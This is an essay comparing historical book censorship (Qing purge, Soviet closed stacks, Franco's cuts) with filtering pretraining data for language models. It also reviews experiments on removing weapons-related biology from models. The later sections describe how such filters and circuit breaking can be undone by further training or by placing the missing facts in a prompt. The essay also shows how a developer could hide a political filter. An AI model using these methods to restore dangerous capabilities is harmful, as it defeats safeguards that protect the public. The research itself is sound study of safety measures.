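The emperor kept his promise of immunity in one early case. The governor-general of two southern provinces found that relatives of the poet Qu Dajun still owned his writings, which had long been illegal, and proposed the death penalty. The emperor answered that only the books had to be destroyed. Leniency towards owners helped the purge, because people hide fewer books when surrendering them is safe.

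Officials soon had strong incentives to find offensive books. In 1776 the governor of Jiangxi reported more than 8,000 volumes, after offering owners and booksellers double the price. The emperor took this as proof that the governors of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two richer and more literate provinces, had been making excuses. The Jiangsu governor promised door-to-door inspections by local gentry. The Zhejiang governor sent men who were waiting for teaching posts back to their home districts to find books through family connections, and ranked them for appointment by how many they brought in. Between April and July 1777 his province submitted 1,319 books. Rewarding every seizure, with no penalty for seizing a harmless book, encourages false alarms, and so does judging a classifier only by how much forbidden text it catches.

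The censors banned books mainly for hostility to the Manchus, and histories of the late Ming were their main target. They sometimes banned everything an author had written, as they did with Lü Liuliang, a long-dead scholar whose anti-Manchu ideas had inspired a plot. In other cases they ordered changes and let the work survive. The compilers could also favour one account of the past in what they kept. The emperor wanted the early Ming rulers to appear cruel, so the compilers presented the rebellion of Zhang Shicheng, a rival of the Ming founder, as illegitimate but a natural response to tyranny.

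The library, completed in 1782, contained about 3,500 works, which some 3,800 scribes copied by hand. The emperor had seven sets made. Its catalogue described all of these works and, with unusual openness, added shorter notes on about 6,800 others that the editors had considered but left out. But it does not list the thousands of works that the censors destroyed. A scholar could use the catalogue to study the editors' standards of quality in detail and find no sign of the political filter. A model developer could create the same impression by publishing how many pages it dropped as spam or poor writing but omitting those it dropped for political reasons.

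*Forbidden Books* (Schneider, 2024) suggests that the usual figure of nearly 3,000 destroyed works may be an exaggeration, since that is the number of books people handed in for inspection, and the censors still had to decide about each one. Another count gives more than 2,400 banned titles and 400 to 500 that required revision, which together come to nearly the same total. The larger figure may therefore cover every book the censors dealt with, including those they only altered.

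Emperors' edicts and governors' reports are the main evidence for this history, and they are incomplete. The historian R. Kent Guy estimates that between a third and a half of the documents from the campaign's first two years survive. The official record also leaves out some of the trade in banned books. A University of Maryland thesis, *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty*, links censorship to the decline of publishing around the major cities and its growth in more remote places such as Sibao. One family firm there owned the woodblocks for 77 titles, 12 of them banned. A small printer far from the capital had a fair chance of escaping local officials' attention.

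### Glavlit and the closed stacks

Catholic and Qing censors spent most of their effort on books that already existed. The Soviet government tried to stop unwanted texts before they appeared, and then also censored books already in libraries. The Bolsheviks restricted the press within days of taking power in 1917, in a decree they called temporary. In June 1922 they set up Glavlit, the country's main censorship office. *The history of Soviet censorship, June ’70 (14.9)* (1970), from the Soviet dissidents' underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events, contains extracts from Glavlit's founding rules.

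Glavlit had to examine every work intended for publication, including photographs, drawings and maps. Party and state publications were exempt, as was research published by the Academy of Sciences. Instructions from December 1922 told local offices to ban works whose ideology was hostile on basic questions such as religion, economics or nationality. The same instructions told them to delete facts, figures and judgements that compromised the government or the Party from other articles. Censors could therefore remove a statistic that was true but embarrassing.

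*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes how Glavlit made decisions alongside the security police and the Party's Central Committee. In the early years, the head of the local security police was also a deputy head of the local Glavlit office.

In their daily work, the censors relied on a list of forbidden information, which Glavlit usually revised every year. It grew from a few pages in the 1930s to 183 pages in 1987. The list was secret, and the government also stopped telling the public how censorship worked. Golovskoy (1985) dates the last published collections of censorship rules to 1931 and 1936. Because writers and editors could not read the list, they often assumed that more was forbidden than really was. Staff choosing data at an AI company might make the same assumption if they know only that management dislikes "sensitive" material.

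Soviet library purges removed many books that the censors had not meant to ban. In 1926 a report found that regional libraries had mistakenly removed works by Marx, Engels and Lenin. During the 1930s Stalin put many old Bolsheviks on trial, and Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency, ordered libraries to withdraw a rapidly growing number of books. Poorly educated officials, possibly hoping to please their superiors, also removed books that were on no list. The authorities eventually blamed Glavlit's managers for the chaos, and arrested and shot the agency's chief, Sergei Ingulov. His successor then dismissed the people who had removed too many books. Officials could be punished for leaving a book on the shelf or for taking it off, and they could not check the rule with the public.

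Soviet librarians usually moved a withdrawn book to a *spetskhran*, or closed stack, instead of destroying it. Closed stacks began soon after the revolution and reached their final form by the end of the 1930s, according to *Spetskhran as a Distinct Feature of the Soviet System* (Bolshakova, 2025). The one at the Lenin Library in Moscow grew from 36,500 books to 129,956 between 1948 and 1949, and held more than a million items by 1985. Most of its acquisitions were foreign. At the largest library in Leningrad, foreign works made up 97 to 99% of the additions to the closed stack from the 1950s, but only 2% of the additions to the open shelves.

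Libraries kept two catalogues, a public one and a complete one for staff. A reader who did not find a title in the public catalogue could not tell whether the library had hidden the book or never bought it. This soft censorship put readers in a position similar to that of someone who asks a model about an event missing from its training data.

To read a book in the closed section of a Soviet library, a researcher needed a letter stating a precise topic, signed by the head of an institution and stamped with its seal, and had to promise not to repeat what the book contained in writing. By the 1980s the Lenin Library's closed section had 43 seats and as many as 4,500 registered readers a year. In the specialised libraries of the Academy of Sciences, about 1% of people had access. The permit resembled the Catholic licence to read books on the Index. But Catholics knew the Index existed, while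 under the 1973 rules foreigners were not supposed to know about the closed stacks.

The censorship could be reversed because libraries kept the books they hid. Siddiqi cites some estimates that librarians returned at least half of the hidden Russian-language literature to the open shelves after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956. Historians gained access to Glavlit's files in the 1990s. A developer who keeps the text a filter removed can also restore it, by training the current model further or by including the text in the next model's training data.

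### Franco's cuts, still on sale

Between 1936 and 1966, publishers in Spain had to submit every book to a national board of censors, according to an article in The Conversation. The board could approve a book, ban it or demand changes. It objected to sexual content, bad language, criticism of the Catholic Church, opposing political views and unwelcome accounts of the civil war. After 1966 submission was voluntary, but the authorities could still withdraw a published book. Publishers who skipped the review risked losing money if a book was withdrawn, so they had a reason to censor it themselves first.

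The files of Franco's censors survive in a state archive at Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid. They contain reports, letters, manuscripts, proofs and books with passages crossed out, so researchers can often establish exactly what a censor removed and why. In *La censura franquista y el patrimonio bibliográfico*, Cornellà-Detrell (2021) used these files to trace what happened to the censored texts after the new constitution ended censorship in 1978. In many cases, publishers kept printing the censored versions.

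Ira Levin's horror novel *Rosemary's Baby* appeared in Spanish about 20 times between 1980 and 2018, always without two long passages that a censor had removed on religious grounds. The electronic edition lacks them too. In 2001 a book club reissued the cut version of James Baldwin's *Go Tell It on the Mountain* in a series sponsored by UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. Even a complete translation does not always replace the cut one. A full translation of Ian Fleming's *Thunderball* appeared in 1999, but editions in 2003 and 2011 used the cut text again, and the full version is now out of print.

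Cornellà-Detrell also counted the copies of cut and complete editions in the shared catalogue of Spain's state public libraries in 2021. The percentages follow from those counts:

| Book | Cut copies | Complete copies | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Faulkner, *Soldiers' Pay* | 355 | 22 | 94% |
| Dolores Medio, *Nosotros, los Rivero* | 678 | 60 | 92% |
| Alfonso Grosso, *La zanja* | 380 | 654 | 37% |
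| George Orwell, *Burmese Days* | 117 | 224 | 34% |
| Ian Fleming, *Thunderball* | 13 | 188 | 6% |

These examples show that accidents of publishing can decide which text survives. Many libraries hold the complete edition of *La zanja* because it belongs to a prestigious series that they buy automatically. Few hold the cut *Thunderball* because libraries bought little popular fiction under Franco. Medio's novel lost 40 passages in 1953 and appeared in full only in 2018, and 42 of the 60 complete copies are in Asturias, the author's home region. The examples are not a random sample, so they do not show how common cut books are overall.

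Publishers rarely mean to preserve the cuts made by Franco's censors. Many do not know about them, and checking a text against the archive and retranslating it costs money. Several publishers who had opposed Franco reissued censored texts, and publishers in Latin America have reprinted some with the cuts intact. A developer who trained a model on digitised Spanish books would therefore include some censored texts unknowingly, even without applying a political filter. The problem may grow, since Cornellà-Detrell expects more reprints of cut editions as they enter the public domain.

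In October 2024 the University of Glasgow reported that almost all the Spanish films censored under Franco still lack the censored scenes. Studios did not routinely save the cut footage, and the Spanish Film Archive has identified only about a third of the affected films.

Self-censorship is harder to trace than cuts made by censors. When censorship ended, some critics saw no hidden masterpieces appear and concluded that writers had never had any. Cornellà-Detrell replies that many manuscripts had already gone to publishers in Mexico and Argentina, and that writers had stopped writing what they knew they could not publish. Authors also adapted in less obvious ways. Camilo José Cela, a novelist who worked as a censor himself, left a manuscript of *The Hive* containing passages that he never published. One explanation is that he included them as decoys, so that the censors would cut them and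 overlook what he cared about.

### Old methods and new filters

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent in the preparation of a training corpus:

| Method | Past use | Nearest step in data filtering | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The Index's first class; the Qing list of banned titles | A blocklist, or a classifier that drops whole documents | A ban aimed to keep people from the book. A dropped page stays online, and only the model lacks it. |
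| Cut | Catholic expurgation; Franco's deletions | Removing words or passages, or rewriting a page | A cut book has lost its passage. A model may learn the same content from another document. |
| Licence | Doctors' reading licences; Soviet library permits | A complete model for approved users and a filtered one for the public | A licence opened an existing book. A complete model requires separate training. |
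| Secret list | Glavlit's list of forbidden information | An unpublished classifier prompt, word list or threshold | Editors who could not see the list removed too much out of fear. A classifier applies its rule without fear, though it makes other mistakes. |
| Self-censorship | Spanish authors and publishers; Soviet editors | Staff leaving out doubtful sources before any filter runs | Authors left books unwritten. No comparison of the corpus with the web can reveal a text that never existed. |

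Cutting passages is the least reliable of these methods when a censor applies it to training data. A Spanish reader who has only the cut version of *Rosemary's Baby* cannot recover the missing scenes, but a model's training data might also include the English original, reviews that describe the scenes, or a fan's summary. A censor would have to find all of these to erase the scenes rather than just make them rarer.

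A ban on an author may work better on a model than it did on readers. Italian doctors knew which authors they could not read, and could write to Rome, borrow a copy or ask a colleague abroad. A model cannot detect that an author is missing from its training data and retrieve the book unless its developer has given it a search tool. Users can look elsewhere, but they have little reason to when the model's answer is fluent.

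The largest difference between past censorship and filtering training data is the number of people involved. Past censors needed priests, governors, gentry, editors and librarians to carry out their orders, and these people bargained, stalled, overreached and made mistakes. One Leningrad library left a banned history of the Nazi invasion on open access for five years. A few engineers can run a classifier over billions of documents, so far fewer people can object, ignore the order or tell anyone about it. They also leave much less evidence, which may consist of a prompt, a threshold and the discarded text, and the company can delete all three. Outsiders could then reconstruct the filter only if the company had released the finished corpus for comparison with a public archive such as Common Crawl.

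## What historical data and field studies show about the effects of censorship

Archives can show what a censor removed, but not what people would have written or believed without censorship. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison, such as topics the censors mostly ignored or students randomly given uncensored internet access. In most of the cases they have studied, the state also punished people or taught them its own view. A pretraining filter only withholds texts, so the studies are a guide to its effects only where they can separate the effects of missing texts from the effects of fear.

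### Chinese publishing after the Qing purge

The purge that accompanied the *Siku Quanshu* affected some kinds of book much more than others, which allowed Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, to measure its effects. Chinese bibliographers had long sorted books into about 50 standard categories. For each one, Bai and colleagues calculated

censorship = banned books / (banned books + books the compilers accepted)

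The average was 12%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the categories differed) of 16 percentage points. Chronicle history, imperial decrees, military strategy and religion scored highest, and medicine was among the lowest. The researchers then used 161,007 titles published between 1662 and 1949, taken from a catalogue of surviving Chinese books, to check whether heavily censored categories fell behind the others after the purge began. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all categories equally, such as population growth, and any lasting differences in popularity between categories.

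Before 1773, the categories followed similar trends. From 1773 to 1839, a category one standard deviation more censored than another had roughly 15 to 18% fewer titles than the earlier trends would imply. The gap closed after 1840.

Bai and colleagues link the revival to the weakening of the state, which lost the Opium War to Britain in 1842 and then faced a vast civil war. Foreign powers forced China to open certain cities, the "treaty ports", to trade. During the purge, publication in heavily censored categories had become about 13% less likely both in the future treaty ports and elsewhere. It then recovered in the treaty ports while still declining in other places. State publishers did not return to the restricted categories until the dynasty fell.

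Most of the decline was in books that no official had banned. Keywords from the titles of banned books made up only 2.3% of all title keywords, and the use of other keywords fell too. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a chilling effect, in which people avoid permitted work because the limits are vague and the penalties are severe. Officials usually just confiscated banned books, but the Qianlong reign also had about 100 prosecutions over writing. In the worst cases, the state executed the author, editor, publisher and members of their families.

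The number of publishers active in a category fell by about 22% for each standard deviation increase in censorship, and this statistically accounts for the whole drop in titles. Few firms lasted long enough to change subject, so most of the change came from publishers leaving the censored categories and, after 1840, from new ones entering.

To distinguish publishers' caution from authors' caution, the researchers looked at authors who had died before the purge and so could not have been frightened by it. Publishers still printed fewer of their works in the censored categories until the 1840s, after which the pattern disappeared. But books in those categories by authors who lived between 1773 and 1839 remained scarce even after publishers were willing to print them, probably because the missing books had never been written.

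Bai and colleagues also tested whether the loss of the banned books did lasting damage. Of 3,102 banned works, 1,783 survive and 1,319 are lost. They recalculated the censorship score separately for the lost and surviving books and found the same decline and recovery in both. This is good evidence against permanent damage from lost books. It is weaker evidence that fear caused the seventy-year decline, because a book that survived in hiding was as unavailable to most writers in 1800 as one that officials had burned.

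The catalogue lists only books that survived into modern times, and 28% of them lack an exact year. Bai and colleagues found no sign that either problem was worse in censored categories. Their method measures only differences between categories, so it would miss the effect if the purge discouraged all writing equally. If authors moved from history to medicine, it would count the move twice, as a loss in one category and a gain in the other.

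A pretraining filter would not have the same chilling effect on writers, who rarely know whether a corpus includes their work and lose little if it does not. It could have that effect on AI companies, which stand between writers and readers as the Qing publishers did. If a government punishes developers for their models' output without clearly stating what is forbidden, they have a reason to filter out related subjects as well.

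### Italian scholars under the Index

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, separate censorship from fear by design. They distinguish the Inquisition, which punished heretics, from the Index, which made books harder to obtain, and estimate what the loss of books could have done without any punishment. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in a shared catalogue of thousands of libraries. They then compared Italy with other regions. The table shows the median number of publications per scholar:

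| Region | 1400–1469 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| All Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

Italian output began to fall around the time the first Indexes appeared. But Italy also suffered wars and plagues and lost trade to the Atlantic ports, so the timing alone does not show that the Indexes caused the decline.

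Blasutto and de la Croix therefore built a mathematical model of how ideas pass between generations, in which books are either conformist or non-conformist. New authors encounter ideas at random in the previous generation's books and keep the best one they find. Printers produce fewer non-conformist books when those books fall behind conformist ones in quality. The Church removes some of the non-conformist books before the next generation can read them. With fewer to draw on, authors find worse non-conformist ideas, so printers shift toward conformist books, and the following generation has even fewer non-conformist ones to learn from.

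A simplified calculation shows how the losses accumulate. Suppose the Church removes 18% of non-conformist books in each generation, and the next generation writes new ones in proportion to the number it can read. For every 100 such books at the start, there are 82 after one generation, 67 after two and 55 after three. In simulations of the full model, which also allows for changes in quality, a censorship rate of 18% was enough to cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% in 1470–1550 to 29% in 1680–1750.

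In the model's main estimate, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. The 43% applies to the logarithm, not the number of publications, so taken literally, a scholar with 20 publications (a natural logarithm of about 3) would have had about 73 (about 4.3). Half of the effect comes from talented people moving to conformist subjects, and half directly from the missing books. By comparison, the average logarithm would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had stayed at their 1470 level instead of falling by about 20%.

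These numbers depend heavily on the model, which assumes that authors build on the books of the previous generation. The study shows how much damage missing books could do if that is true, but there is no Italy without the Index to compare with. China gives a reason for caution, since the restricted subjects revived there even though 43% of the banned works were permanently lost.

Still, this mechanism resembles data filtering more closely than the Qing chilling effect does, because it works without threatening anyone. In the model, scholars move to safe subjects because of the quality of the available ideas, and the researchers add fear only in a separate check. The omissions that Wang and Göksel describe, which spread from one generation of models to the next, could compound in the same way if developers filtered the data for every generation. However, any developer can stop this by going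 back to the original web pages, which Italian scholars could not do with a burned book.

### What state teaching does to readers

Studies of schoolchildren test more directly whether selected text changes beliefs. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics textbook, in different provinces in different years. Students from the same province who started high school a year apart could therefore study different books while living under the same government and penalties, so comparing them largely removes the effect of fear. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009.

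Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These shifts all matched the government's stated aims. The book did not have the intended effect on other subjects. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly, and they became less supportive of environmental protection, which the government had wanted to promote. They invested less in stocks and bonds, in line with their doubts about markets, but their political activity hardly changed.

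Each province adopted the book once it had trained its teachers, not at random, so Cantoni and colleagues compared neighbouring year groups within a province. The students they sampled all attended one elite university. These students could read other views online and knew that the Party shaped the curriculum, yet many of their attitudes still moved in the intended direction. Teachers and an entrance exam reinforced the reform. It also added and reworded material as well as leaving things out, so it is closer to rewriting or reweighting a corpus than to deleting pages.

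Nazi indoctrination left traces in people's beliefs for half a century. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which people rated their agreement with statements about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. It defined "committed" antisemites as those who gave answers of 6 or 7, the most hostile, to three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, their rate was 5.8 percentage points higher than that of everyone else, which was 3.6%.

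The effect was much larger where antisemitism had already been more common. Voigtländer and Voth matched the surveys to local votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. By their estimates, an extra 10 percentage points of such votes goes with about 4.4 points more committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points more among people of other ages. The number of radio subscribers and cinema seats in a town did not predict the increase. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations mattered more than the mass media. However, schools and youth organisations were compulsory everywhere, so the study could not compare towns with and without them.

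The German study cannot isolate the effect of text, since the children also grew up amid persecution and war. Wartime deaths also distort the comparison. Men born in the 1920s show no rise in committed antisemitism, probably because many of the most fanatical volunteered for units with very high casualties. But the study shows that ending a regime's control over what people read does not necessarily undo the beliefs it taught. In towns where indoctrination had worked best, committed antisemitism was also higher than expected among people born long after the war.

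### Beijing students with uncensored internet

If a fact is missing from a model but still online, users can look for it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how many people do so when searching is easy. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, set aside the 331 who already had tools for getting past China's internet controls, and randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools available, which took less than a minute to set up.

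Only 55% of the students who received the subscription alone activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. Students with free access but no further encouragement spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites, even when they regularly used the tool for other purposes.

Another randomly chosen group of students received the tool and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they received newsletters about foreign news sites and how coverage there differed from domestic reports. The newsletters had little effect. The students then received four short quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students started reading the site, and many continued after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the group paid to keep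 the tool.

Reading uncensored news changed what the students thought. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford SCCEI research brief on the experiment, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They also became more pessimistic about the economy and more critical of the government. On Chen and Yang's combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and plans, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile of all the students. More of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to protest.

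Fear does not seem to explain why the other students stayed away. A payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade somebody afraid of the police. Chen and Yang also asked a random half of the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and asked the other half using a method that concealed each person's answer. The shares without complete trust were 68.9% and 69.7% respectively, so students were apparently not hiding their opinions. Those who stayed away did so mainly because they did not expect uncensored news to be worth reading.

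The knowledge did not spread far either. When one student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Students knew that censorship existed but could not fully correct for it. Chen and Yang cite an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people formed biased beliefs because they did not account for missing information, even though the experiment did not involve politics.

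The participants were students at selective universities, and about a quarter of them left the study before the final survey, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. But young, educated and technically able people should be the most likely to look beyond a censored source. If most of them did not, the fact that a deleted page is still online offers limited protection to users of a filtered model.

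### Why it matters whether people notice

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts compares Chinese internet censorship to a tax. The state makes some information slower, more expensive or less convenient to reach, and can let determined people reach it because most will not make the effort. New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises her three kinds of censorship. Fear means threatening people with punishment for spreading or reading something. Friction means making it harder or more expensive to find. Flooding means publishing other material to distract readers or dilute the message.

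A threat works only on people who know about it. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts says the Chinese government directs fear particularly at journalists and prominent social media users. Friction and flooding, by contrast, redirect people without making the censorship obvious, Roberts says in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018).

Filtering pretraining data is a form of friction, because users must look elsewhere for whatever the model lacks. Repeating approved pages in the training data, or adding synthetic ones, is closer to flooding. Developers can use all of these methods without threatening users.

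Friction can fail when people notice it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied what happened when China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. About 53% therefore kept using Instagram, which now required software that bypassed the block. Within a day, one such app rose from the 1,229th most downloaded in China to the sixth.

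The software also opened sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter registrations from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users followed entertainers and athletes. But Chinese Wikipedia pages blocked in China received about 160,000 more views than usual, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Among Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week of the block as normal registration numbers would predict.

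People who got round the firewall wanted to continue a habit, and came across political material only afterwards. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the familiar backlash in which banning something makes more people want it, because Instagram itself lost nearly half its users. They expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, there is no good substitute, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. China had avoided such a shock with Google by slowing the company's services for years before blocking them completely.

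The size of the effect is uncertain because few people tag their posts with a location and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China. The timing is more convincing, since app downloads, Twitter registrations and page views all jumped together. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where there was no block.

A model's refusal resembles the Instagram block in that the user wanted an answer, knows that the model did not give it, and can try another model. Text missing from a corpus does not interrupt users in this way, unless a new version of a model can no longer answer questions that people used to ask the old one. A censor who wanted to avoid a gateway effect would therefore have reason to prefer soft censorship and to introduce it gradually.

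A crisis can also send people looking for information, even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the early outbreak led people to bypass the firewall and then read about unrelated subjects that the state had long censored. Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel of friction", according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. A model trained on filtered data has the same weakness if an emergency makes its users consult live news, where they may find the history it omits.

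### Could suppressed ideas return to a filtered model?

The Qing revival depended on surviving copies, publishers who could enter the market, a weaker state, and readers who still wanted the books. The prospects for a filtered model differ in all four respects.

The easiest condition to meet is that copies survive, because filtering training data removes nothing from the web. Writers also keep producing new work on the filtered subject, whereas many Qing authors never wrote what they otherwise would have. But deleting the discarded text could destroy the last usable copy if the page has since disappeared from the web or the text came from a private collection that only the developer had.

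Qing printers worked mostly from carved woodblocks, which cost much less to start with than movable type, so small firms could respond quickly when control weakened. New AI developers would find this harder, because training a large language model from scratch is far too expensive for most of them. They could instead add the missing text to an open-weight model, though this would take extra data, as Rathi and Radford found in their medical experiment. Foreign developers might serve the same role as the treaty ports, if people can reach their models.

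A weaker state would not change a finished model, because the model's parameters stay the same when the law changes. But developers replace their models far more often than once in seventy years, so a company that wanted to restore a subject could do it in the next training run, much faster than Chinese publishing recovered. The company would have to know that something was missing, though, and many Spanish publishers after Franco did not. Companies that depend on the government might also be slower to change, as the Qing state publishers were.

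The hardest condition to meet may be demand for the censored material. Bai and colleagues cannot separate readers' renewed interest from publishers' renewed willingness to cover the restricted subjects, but publishers would have had little reason to return to those subjects if nobody had wanted the books. The Beijing students could already reach uncensored news but ignored it until somebody gave them a reason to try it. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. If a model's training data was filtered secretly, the developer may be the only one who knows where to look.

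## What training experiments show filtering can and cannot do

AI researchers can measure what a filter does by comparing two models that differ only in their training data, a kind of experiment that historians cannot run on Qing censorship. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly to find out whether a developer can keep dangerous science out of a model. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of what a pretraining filter does, although none of them filtered out a political view.

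### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. The models had the same design and settings, so any difference between them came from the data.

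The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model had compiled by extracting technical terms from 15,231 research papers on risky biology and then checking each one. This stage flagged about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later material. In one test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage ran the flagged documents through a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, and those classified as harmless went back into the corpus. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

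The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four answers per question. It covers knowledge related to biological weapons but is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also gave a second version, in which the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

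| Filter | Risky biology, multiple choice | Risky biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list for the web text, both stages for the later material | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to roughly the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half their advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for choosing among options. Their scores on general tests barely changed, even when the keyword list alone removed a twelfth of the web text. A developer could therefore remove a whole subject, along with much harmless text, without any sign of it in the standard test results that companies publish.

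### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the model might. They trained each model further on the risky papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, the team protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as post-training methods like this one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapts a filtered open-weight model to its own business is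 therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, the team claims only that filtering resists tampering. They expect that enough good data would defeat it, but hope such data will be hard to get. The exam and its collections of papers reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. Someone restoring a model's knowledge of a censored political event would seldom face that cost, because news reports about the event may be free online.

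The barrier may also be lower than 300 million tokens suggests. In *DETER* (2026), a model of about one billion parameters trained on filtered data caught up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles after training on about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. Training the model against the filtered-out text during pretraining, instead of only leaving it out, raised the figure to 2.09 million. These results are not directly comparable with O'Brien's, since a model may learn to predict the wording of medical articles long before it can pass an exam on them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information is the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models relearned slowly, because mathematically equivalent versions of one model can relearn at different speeds.

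Someone who has the missing facts can get around filtering by putting them in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

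These results support the earlier argument that a filter cannot stop a user from pasting in a banned article and having the model summarise it and reason about it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the removed knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the risky papers in two ways, one with errors a non-expert would miss and one with glaring errors, and added the results to the later training material. The false papers gave no clear benefit beyond filtering and often raised the models' exam scores, possibly by teaching them the exam's vocabulary. The team suspects the method failed partly because the language model rewrote each paper separately, so the errors never formed a consistent story, a problem that a government with a single official history would not have.

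### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor filter

Filtering had a smaller effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a "medium" model of unstated size on the rest. It scored 30.8% on questions about such weapons, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 points of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing, which they describe as a 33% reduction. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 35% and 50% of the advantage on the multiple-choice exam. Anthropic's filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge.

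Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing the harmful content, scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model alone and also tried adding a prompted classifier as a second step. The two-step version slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differed too much from the test documents and because harm is hard to define in a prompt.

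A censor would have at least as much trouble defining hostility to a government. The result also suggests that developers and auditors cannot judge a filter by its classifier's test score. They have to train a model on the filtered text and see what it has learned.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that discards whole documents loses harmless text along with the targeted material, and it misses brief mentions in the documents it keeps. An article about hydroponic farming, for instance, may contain one passage about food poisoning. In their medical experiment, Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with filtering only the medical words and phrases inside them. To filter the words, they either replaced them with a blank marker or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

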